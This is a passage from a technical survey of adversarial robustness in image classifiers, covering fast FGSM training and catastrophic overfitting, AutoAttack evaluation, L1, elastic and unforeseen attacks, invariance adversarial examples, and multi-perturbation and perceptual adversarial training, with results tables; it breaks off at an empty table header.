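To avoid the cost of PGD training, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to FGSM with a small change, starting from a random point anywhere in the ball. They tested the results on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step PGD attack from ten starting points, at a budget of 8/255:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
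|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

The two failed networks were fairly robust earlier in training, then lost all their robustness within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a case in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so a defender who tracked only that number would have seen a sudden improvement.

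Wong and colleagues suspected that the problem was a lack of variety in the training attacks. When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network might learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD attacks while forcing every pixel's final change to plus or minus ε. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD, so the lack of variety was not the main cause.

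In their account, the random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and the loss is closer to linear over short distances. FGSM with no random start and its step cut to 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. They measured linearity by the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which equals 1 if the loss is linear. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch as gradient masking set in.

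The random start only postpones the problem to larger budgets. With the recommended step size, it worked up to a budget of 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. As a simple safeguard, Wong and colleagues also suggested running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping training when accuracy drops. This kept plain FGSM's robust accuracy at 38.86%, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended so early.

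Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when gradients at nearby points differ in direction. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with FGSM. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes another remedy, N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise and does not clip the result back into the ball.

### One-step training and stronger tests since 2025

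Researchers now usually test image defences with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four parts: two self-adjusting versions of PGD with different loss functions, the gradient attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can expose gradient masking. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

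By this test, the best one-step methods have nearly caught up with PGD training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained over twenty methods on the same network with the same settings. Their CIFAR-10 results include:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 42.49 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 48.27 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
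| NuAT (one step) | 80.98 | 54.63 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 54.17 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

NuAT penalises a network for inconsistent outputs around an image. It beats basic PGD training by almost six points and comes within half a point of the PGD version that averages the network's weights during training, in about two-fifths of the time. Pan and Yao conclude that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but these figures better support "match". The two PGD-trained networks lose only two to four points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, which is decent support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture.

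The collapse remains a risk. Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that scored best against PGD on held-out images. This is a form of early stopping, and it probably explains why plain FGSM ends at 37% rather than zero. Another one-step method in their comparison, ELLE, averaged 47.2% against 50-step PGD but 32.5% against AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Those numbers are consistent with two sound runs and a third in which AutoAttack broke the network almost completely but PGD did not. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a recipe reached 49.62% against AutoAttack with a modified step, but collapsed in one of three runs with the ordinary FGSM step.

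Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the FGSM pattern as a trigger that the network learns to recognise, similar to the 2016 explanation of label leaking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the network's weights.

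*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that many robustness tests use unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and it ranks existing attack implementations by how well they perform under the same conditions. *Auto-ART* describes evidence that TRADES, a well-established training method, can mask gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates.

### Budgets larger than the trained one

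Even a thorough attack search covers only the set of perturbations the defender chose. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained networks with larger budgets, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined gradually, but the MNIST network's fell sharply just beyond its training budget of 0.3. They suggest that the MNIST network had learned thresholds tuned to that budget. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a filter that treats everything up to 0.3 as black completely removes a change of 0.3 to a black pixel but lets through a change of 0.35.

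Training at a larger budget did not solve this. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports attempts at budgets up to 1.0, and none above 0.3 succeeded. No method could succeed at 0.5 or above, because the attacker can make all images identical. That explanation does not apply at 0.4, where the failure may come from the training procedure.

Networks trained with a one-step attack can be less robust at budgets either smaller or larger than the one they trained on. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each image. PGD-trained networks did at least as well at smaller budgets as at the trained one, as expected from the inclusion rule. Many papers still report robustness at a single budget, usually 8/255, but *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training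 Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at four.

A defender who trains with a weak attack search can gain robustness by training on a smaller budget than the attacker will use. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested networks at 8/255. With early stopping, the network trained on FGSM steps of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 36.35% for the one trained on steps of 8/255.

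## 2017 to 2020: image classifiers robust to one kind of change meet another

After publishing their PGD-trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues held a public competition to attack it. The rules let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same L∞ limit as in training. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped this limit and looked for attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

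### L1 attacks on an L∞-trained network

Their attack, EAD, searches for the change δ that minimises

$$c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\beta\,\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here f falls as a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, and stops falling once the confidence reaches a level that the attacker chooses. The weights c and β set the balance between fooling the network and keeping the change small, and a larger β puts the change into fewer pixels. Sharma and Chen computed the attacks on three undefended networks and then tried them on the hardened one, so they never used its gradients. For 1,000 test images, with any wrong answer counting as a success, the results included:

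| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average L1 size | Average L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9 | 19.2 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5 | 34.3 | 0.97 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 99.6 | 57.7 | 1.00 |
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9 | 270.5 | 0.80 |

On MNIST images, the PGD attack changes the average pixel by about 0.35, while EAD at confidence 30 makes a total change equal to switching 34 of the 784 pixels from black to white. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong digit, EAD succeeded up to 98.5% of the time and PGD 68.5%.

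Whether this counts as breaking the defence depends on how large a change the attacker should be allowed to make. Mądry and colleagues claimed robustness only up to 0.3, and no classifier can withstand an L∞ budget above 0.5. Sharma and Chen reply that L∞ is a poor measure of what people see. In their sample images, PGD leaves visible noise even at 0.3, while EAD changes some pixels by 0.8 and the picture looks much cleaner. They judged this by eye and did not test it on other people. They are right that the L∞ norm doesn't reflect whether one pixel was altered or all 784. But every classifier fails if changes are unlimited, and they don't say how large an L1 change should be allowed.

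### Five kinds of attack at many budgets

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, objected that studies like this one tested each attack at a single budget and on small images. They used full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and five kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the budget limits | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 1 to 32 |
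| L2 | The straight-line size of the change | 150 to 4,800 |
| L1 | The sum of all changes | 9,562.5 to 612,000 |
| JPEG | The largest change to any number in the image's JPEG encoding | 0.03125 to 1 |
| Elastic | How far each pixel can move, before smoothing | 0.25 to 16 |

The elastic attack warps the image by shifting every pixel slightly, with the shifts smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together. Each budget is double the one before, and there are 32 attacks in all. Kang and colleagues trained networks against each kind of attack at a range of budgets and tested every network against all 32. Each attack was designed to make the network choose a randomly selected wrong class.

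Training on elastic attacks with budgets of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that size but lowered it against every other kind of attack. Training on the other attacks did protect against weak elastic ones.

L2 training transferred better than L∞ training. L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate than L∞-trained ones against L∞ attacks but more accurate against the other four kinds. The inclusion rule may explain part of this. These photographs have 150,528 colour values, so changing all of them by 12 gives an L2 size of about 4,660. The largest L2 ball therefore contains every L∞ change of up to 12, whereas even an L∞ budget of 32 excludes an attack that changes a few values by 100.

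### Calibrated budgets

Elastic and L∞ budgets measure different things, so comparing the two attacks at an equal budget, such as 4, is meaningless. Comparing them at one arbitrary budget each is little better. If the chosen budgets make the L∞ attack nearly harmless and the elastic attack very damaging, any network will seem robust to the first and weak against the second, whichever attack it trained on.

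Kang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by removing some of their own results: those for the smallest budgets of the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the largest budgets of L∞ and L2. In the remaining results, L1 looked like a stronger attack than L∞, L2 or JPEG, and training on other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks. The full results contradicted both impressions.

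They recommend choosing the range of budgets by its effect on networks trained against the same attack. At the smallest budget, such a network should be about as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images. At the largest, the attack should either cut its accuracy substantially or change the images enough to confuse people.

Their follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), turned this into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA. It tests networks on six attacks that the defender should not use in training: L1, elastic, JPEG, and three new ones that cover parts of the image with simulated fog, snowflakes or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises the fog or snow to fool the network, which makes it much more harmful than random fog or snow.

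The calibration works as follows. For each attack A and budget ε, the researchers train several networks against A and record the best accuracy that any of them reaches, written ATA(A, ε). They then pick six budgets for each attack, ε₁ to ε₆, so that these best accuracies decline in roughly the same way as they do for L∞. A network M gets the score

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

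where Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. For elastic attacks, the six best accuracies run from 85.9% at the smallest budget to 22.5% at the largest and add up to 402. A network whose own six accuracies add up to 201 scores 50, meaning that it does half as well as networks that knew what was coming. The benchmark's main figure is the average score over the six unforeseen attacks. Some of the results were:

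| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against L∞ | Average score, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, budget 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

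Training on L∞ attacks tripled the score against attacks it had not included, so robustness does transfer. But a defender who tested only against L∞ attacks would choose a training budget of 16 over 4, losing almost five points against unforeseen attacks and nine points of clean accuracy. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a short account of the same research, describes a case where further L∞ training barely changed accuracy against L∞ attacks but lowered it against L1 attacks.

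Kang and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because training at large L∞ budgets fits the network closely to L∞ changes. This is a better explanation than falling clean accuracy, which can't fully explain the decline. The network trained at the largest L2 budget has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and still scores 50.5. L2 training improved robustness to every unforeseen attack except fog, but even the best L2 network gets only about half the accuracy of networks trained on the attack being tested.

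Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) expanded the benchmark under the same title. Their version has nineteen attacks, and its main score is the average accuracy over eight of them. They checked with human viewers that pictures remain recognisable under the standard attack budgets. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, an L∞-trained one 10.0% and an L2-trained one 13.9%. The advantage of L2 training looks less general here, because it comes almost entirely from the JPEG attack, where the L2-trained network got 39.7% right and the L∞-trained one 6.9%.

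Some newer networks with no adversarial training did better than both. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 19.2%, although an L∞ attack at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. A network can therefore have no L∞ robustness and still withstand some other attacks. The comparison does not show that adversarial training is useless, because ConvNeXt-V2-large also had a more modern design and far more training data than the ResNet-50 networks.

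### Blur, fog and rotation

Natural distortions have no attacker behind them, but they too differ from the changes a network was trained on. L∞ robustness does not carry over to rotation, for example. Turning a picture by a few degrees moves its edges, which changes many pixels by far more than a typical L∞ budget allows. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found that state-of-the-art classifiers were vulnerable to rotations and shifts, and that gradient-based searches could not reliably find the worst ones. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, on one simple task, robustness to small L∞ changes and robustness to rotations and shifts are nearly mutually exclusive.

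*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) starts from an earlier finding on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training helps against noise and many kinds of blur but hurts under fog and reduced contrast. Under the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 85.66%, compared with 55.29% for an adversarially trained one.

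They explain this by spatial frequency. High frequencies carry fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, so it copes better when noise or blur corrupts that detail. But it also makes the network depend more on the broad patterns, which fog and low contrast distort. When Yin and colleagues added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, because when they trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

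Researchers disagreed about the overall effect of L∞ training on robustness to common distortions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that the training can strongly reduce this robustness, and notes that two earlier studies had found the opposite. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, blame the training budget. Earlier studies had used publicly available robust networks, whose budgets were chosen for resisting attacks. On a standard set of fifteen distortions of CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network got 74.5% right, an L∞-trained network with a budget of 8/255 got 73.8%, and one with a budget of 1/255 got 82.7%.

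A small budget can help considerably, but the benefit is uneven. Fog and low contrast remained harder for the adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, and on 100 ImageNet classes the best adversarial training raised average accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, the simpler method of adding random noise to half of the training images did better than the best adversarial training, with 85.0% accuracy compared with 83.4%.

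The size of the budget doesn't explain every negative result. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) tuned an adversarial attack and six natural distortions, including blur, elastic warping and a large dot covering part of the image, so that each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by ten percentage points. Adversarial training increased the accuracy lost to natural distortions, in some cases doubling it. Their attack must have been very weak, since a budget of 1/255 lowered the accuracy of Hou and Liu's ordinary CIFAR-10 network by 37 points. The larger losses may be due to Gulshad's team using networks already trained on ImageNet, or to their choice of distortions.

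Gulshad and colleagues also found that training on natural distortions helped against the adversarial attack. It recovered the whole ten-point loss on two photo datasets, one of birds and one of cars. Because the attack was so weak, this result is little evidence about robustness at the usual budgets.

### When the allowed set is too wide

A defender might respond by training against a much larger set of changes. Besides lowering clean accuracy, this can teach the network to give wrong answers. The min-max problem assigns every altered image the label of the original, which is wrong whenever an allowed change alters what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such cases in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call an image an invariance adversarial example if a small change has altered its true label but the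 network still gives the old one.

Their argument starts from the observation that a small change to an image can alter its true label while a larger one leaves it the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Suppose that shifting the same 3 slightly to one side changes 60 pixels but leaves it a 3. A network trained to ignore changes of fewer than 20 pixels may misread the shifted 3, while one trained to ignore changes of up to 60 pixels learns to call the 5 a 3. No limit on the number of changed pixels avoids both errors, because the shift changes more pixels than turning the 3 into a 5 does.

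A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify every image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

This problem arises because an image's label depends on what the image shows. A fraudulent payment remains fraudulent however the fraudster disguises it, so training a fraud detector on fraudulent payments that are too heavily disguised lowers its accuracy but leaves their labels correct.

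To test the argument on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a digit and searches for the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changes the digit to look more like that image, within a limit. One version was designed to change as few pixels as possible, and the others changed each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. The researchers also edited some digits by hand.

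Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with an equal number of unmodified digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program's results, and the share of relabelled images on which each network agreed with the people, were:

| Limit on the change | Images relabelled by people (%) | Undefended network agrees (%) | L∞-trained network agrees (%) | L2-trained network agrees (%) |
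|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55 | 80 | 56 | 27 |
| 0.3 per pixel | 21 | 33 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 per pixel | 37 | 51 | 16 | 19 |

The L∞-trained network was trained with a budget of 0.3, and within that budget it missed every label change that people saw. The percentages for 0.3 come from only about twenty images, and the undefended network was also wrong on most of them. Still, both hardened networks did worse than the undefended one in every row. At the larger limit of 0.4, editing by hand worked far better than the program, and people gave a new label to 88% of the hand-edited digits.

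One network had been mathematically proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it is based on the original label, even when the digit itself has changed.

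The inclusion rule has the same limitation, because it measures all the losses against the original label. If the allowed set includes changes that make the original label wrong, a low loss on those images means the classifier is mislabeling them.

Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the altered digits, and even training with budgets below 0.1 made a network worse on these images than an undefended one.

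Such networks can still score well on ordinary test images because the data contain shortcuts. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to each pixel don't affect this count much. In a simple model by Tramèr and colleagues, the sign of one feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the label in 99% of the collected data, but only because the collectors removed unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second feature is 99% accurate under any change of up to 0.99 per feature, when judged by the original labels. But a change of that size can move the first feature from +0.5 to −0.49, which reverses the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

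A defender who knows that a feature should not matter can vary it at random during training, which makes the network less likely to use it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

These experiments are also relevant to the L1 attacks of 2017. The program's successful few-pixel attacks changed 26 pixels on average, so their average L1 size was at most 26. Sharma and Chen's attack with a 94.5% success rate had an average L1 size of 34. If a defender trained against every L1 change of that size, many of those changes would turn one digit into another.

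The problem is less visible for photographs because the usual budgets are small. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images can reliably fool human labellers. That is about three times the standard training budget of 8/255, though some defences have aimed for robustness at 32/255. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class, while random noise of the same size has no such effect.

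## 2019 to 2026: training on several attacks and for unforeseen ones

A defender can train on several smaller sets of changes, one for each kind of attack, instead of enlarging a single ball until it covers every likely attack. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh compared two ways of doing this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

### Average and worst-case training

Suppose there are n kinds of attack with allowed sets S₁ to Sₙ. For each training image, the defender can minimise one of two losses:

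$$L_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\qquad\qquad L_{\max}=\max_{i}\ \max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Average and worst-case training both run all n attacks on each image, so the computation spent on attacks grows in proportion to n. Average training uses all the results, while worst-case training uses only the one with the highest loss. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's costs faces the same choice between an average and a worst case.

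The worst-case loss is the ordinary adversarial training loss for the union of the sets, so the inclusion rule covers any attack that stays inside one of them. The matching measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all of the attacks. If a network is 60% accurate against each of two attacks, its union accuracy can be from 20% to 60%, depending on how often they succeed on the same images.

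Combining two trained networks, each robust to a different attack, is no substitute for training on both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the combination may be robust to neither.

### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

Tramèr and Boneh proved that some pairs of attacks conflict completely. They used the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many noisy ones. An L∞ attacker can reverse the noisy features but barely move the strong one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spreading that budget over 10,000 noisy features shifts their average, 0.03 in the earlier example, by only 0.0002.

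Each attack is easy to resist alone. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate under the L∞ attack, and one that uses only the average of the noisy features is more than 99% accurate under the L1 attack. But each fails almost completely against the other attack, and no classifier can do well against both.

To see why, consider an input whose strong feature indicates +1 while its noisy features lean towards −1. It could be a +1 example whose noisy features an L∞ attacker has reversed, or a −1 example whose strong feature an L1 attacker has reversed. The two cases produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so the classifier can't tell them apart. Let p be the probability that it answers +1 on such inputs, and q the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite kind, where the strong feature indicates −1 and the noisy ones lean towards +1. With both labels equally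 common, its accuracies are

$$\text{under the } L_\infty \text{ attack: } \tfrac12(1+p-q)\qquad\qquad \text{under the } L_1 \text{ attack: } \tfrac12(1+q-p)$$

These always add up to 1. A classifier with 95% accuracy against one attack therefore has at most 5% against the other, and its average accuracy against the two can't exceed the 50% that a classifier gets by always answering +1.

### Digits and photographs

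Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are far more complicated than this task, and on images they found a milder conflict. Their MNIST networks faced budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Trained on | No attack | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
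| All three, average | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, worst case | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Training on all three attacks lowered clean accuracy by one or two points and raised union accuracy from under 7% to about 50%. But the worst-case network was 16 to 19 points less accurate against each attack than the network trained on that attack alone.

Gradient masking explains part of this loss. Both multi-attack networks learned a threshold at 0.3, as L∞-trained MNIST networks do. An L1 or L2 attacker can push some pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD can't find which pixels to push. The worst-case network got 75.7% right against L2 attacks by PGD but only 59.7% against an L2 attack that uses no gradients. Training on a thorough gradient search can therefore mask gradients too, a problem that researchers had associated with one-step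 training.

On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1, the worst-case network reached a union accuracy of 61.1%. The better of the two single-attack networks reached 53.1%, and 66.2% would have been possible without any conflict between the two kinds of robustness. The worst-case network's clean accuracy was 91.2%, about the same as with L∞ training (92.0%) or L1 training (90.8%), while an undefended network had 95.7%.

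An attacker can also mix two attacks, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. The result can lie outside both sets, where the inclusion rule gives no protection. Against a linear classifier, mixing two Lp attacks does no more harm than the stronger one alone, because the drop in score is an average of the drops each would cause alone, weighted by β and 1 − β. The CIFAR-10 network behaved almost like a linear one, and its accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker mixed L∞ and L1 changes. Mixing L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts did more harm, lowering the accuracy of networks trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

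### Merging the attacks into one search

If PGD always found the worst change in each ball, worst-case training would be exactly the right method for maximising robustness to the union. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that it falls short because it runs a separate search in each ball and compares only the end points. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), merges the searches:

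1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
2. Take one trial step for each norm. The L∞ step moves every pixel by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step moves only the few pixels with the largest gradients.
3. Return each trial point to the nearest point in its own ball.
4. Keep the trial point with the highest loss, and repeat from the first step.

The search can switch between norms along the way, but it always ends inside one of the balls. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, the accuracies in per cent were:

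| Trained on | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, worst case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The MSD network's union accuracy is only one point below its L∞ accuracy, so nearly every image that withstands the L∞ attacks also withstands the others. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower than with L∞ training and nine points lower than with L2 training. The L1-trained network does badly even against L1 attacks, because it learned to resist PGD and the test also included attacks that use no gradients.

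MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, worst-case training passed 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while MSD passed 50% in about 40% of runs. The best MSD network reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for worst-case training.

Robustness to several norms remains low on harder image sets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised sub-networks, reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. Tests that use only one norm miss this weakness. When *Auto-ART* tested ten models from a public robustness leaderboard on several norms, their worst-case accuracy averaged 23.5 points below their L∞ accuracy.

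### A bound for unforeseen attacks

All of these methods need a list of attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when training on one set of changes S protects against a larger set T that the defender doesn't know. They call the attacker foreseen if T lies inside S, the case the inclusion rule covers, and unforeseen if T contains all of S and more. An attacker who swaps L∞ changes for L1 changes fits neither definition, so in their tests the attacker can always use the trained attack as well as a new one.

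Their bound treats a network as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier g. The *variation* of the features over a set N is the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an input, averaged over the data:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)}\big\lVert h(u)-h(v)\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

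$$L_T-L_S\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where σ limits how fast the output of g can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The proof is short. Take the worst version of an input in T and the worst in S. Both belong to T, so their features are no further apart than the maximum in the definition, and their losses differ by at most ρσ times that distance.

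The defender can't compute V(h,T) without knowing T, and can only hope that reducing V(h,S) will reduce it too. This works if there is an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, such that V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every network the defender might train. Such a function exists for linear features when S and T are Lp balls. If T is a ball with twice the radius of S, for example, the variation doubles. If the defender trains only on clean images, S contains a single point and its variation is always zero, so V(h,S) doesn't limit V(h,T). Nobody has proved that s exists for deep networks, but Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each of two training attacks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over larger L∞ and L2 sets.

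Their remedy, variation regularisation, adds λ times the variation over S to the training loss. A version of PGD estimates it by moving two points apart at once. They tested it against larger L∞ and L2 changes, a spatial attack called StAdv that bends the image slightly, and ReColor, which alters its colours. For one CIFAR-10 network design, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training | No attack | Training attack | Training attack or StAdv | All attacks |
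|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| L2 with variation penalty | 85.21 | 67.38 | 34.40 | 11.77 |
| L∞ | 82.83 | 47.47 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| L∞ with variation penalty | 72.91 | 48.84 | 18.62 | 12.59 |

The penalty does not reduce accuracy against the training attack, but it lowers clean accuracy by three points in one case and ten in the other. With a larger network, clean accuracy fell by 13 points, from 85.93% to 72.73%. An attacker who can choose among all the attacks still succeeds on most images. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that the penalty adds computation to training.

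### Perceptual adversarial training

A defender can also choose a training set that already contains most of the attacks likely to appear. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to train on every change that people wouldn't notice. They measured change with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images. If φ(x) is the list of all the network's internal activations for image x, rescaled so that no layer dominates, the distance is

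$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

To check this measure, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of people who noticed a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed from the activations of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

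Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is the usual min-max problem with a limit on LPIPS distance. Returning a point to the allowed set is difficult, so the attack maximises the loss minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. The distance can use the activations of the network being trained or those of AlexNet. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. The union covers L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor attacks, and the last column gives accuracy under a thorough LPIPS attack. The final row comes from Dai and colleagues, who added their variation penalty to PAT and used half the usual LPIPS limit.

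| Training | No attack | Union | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
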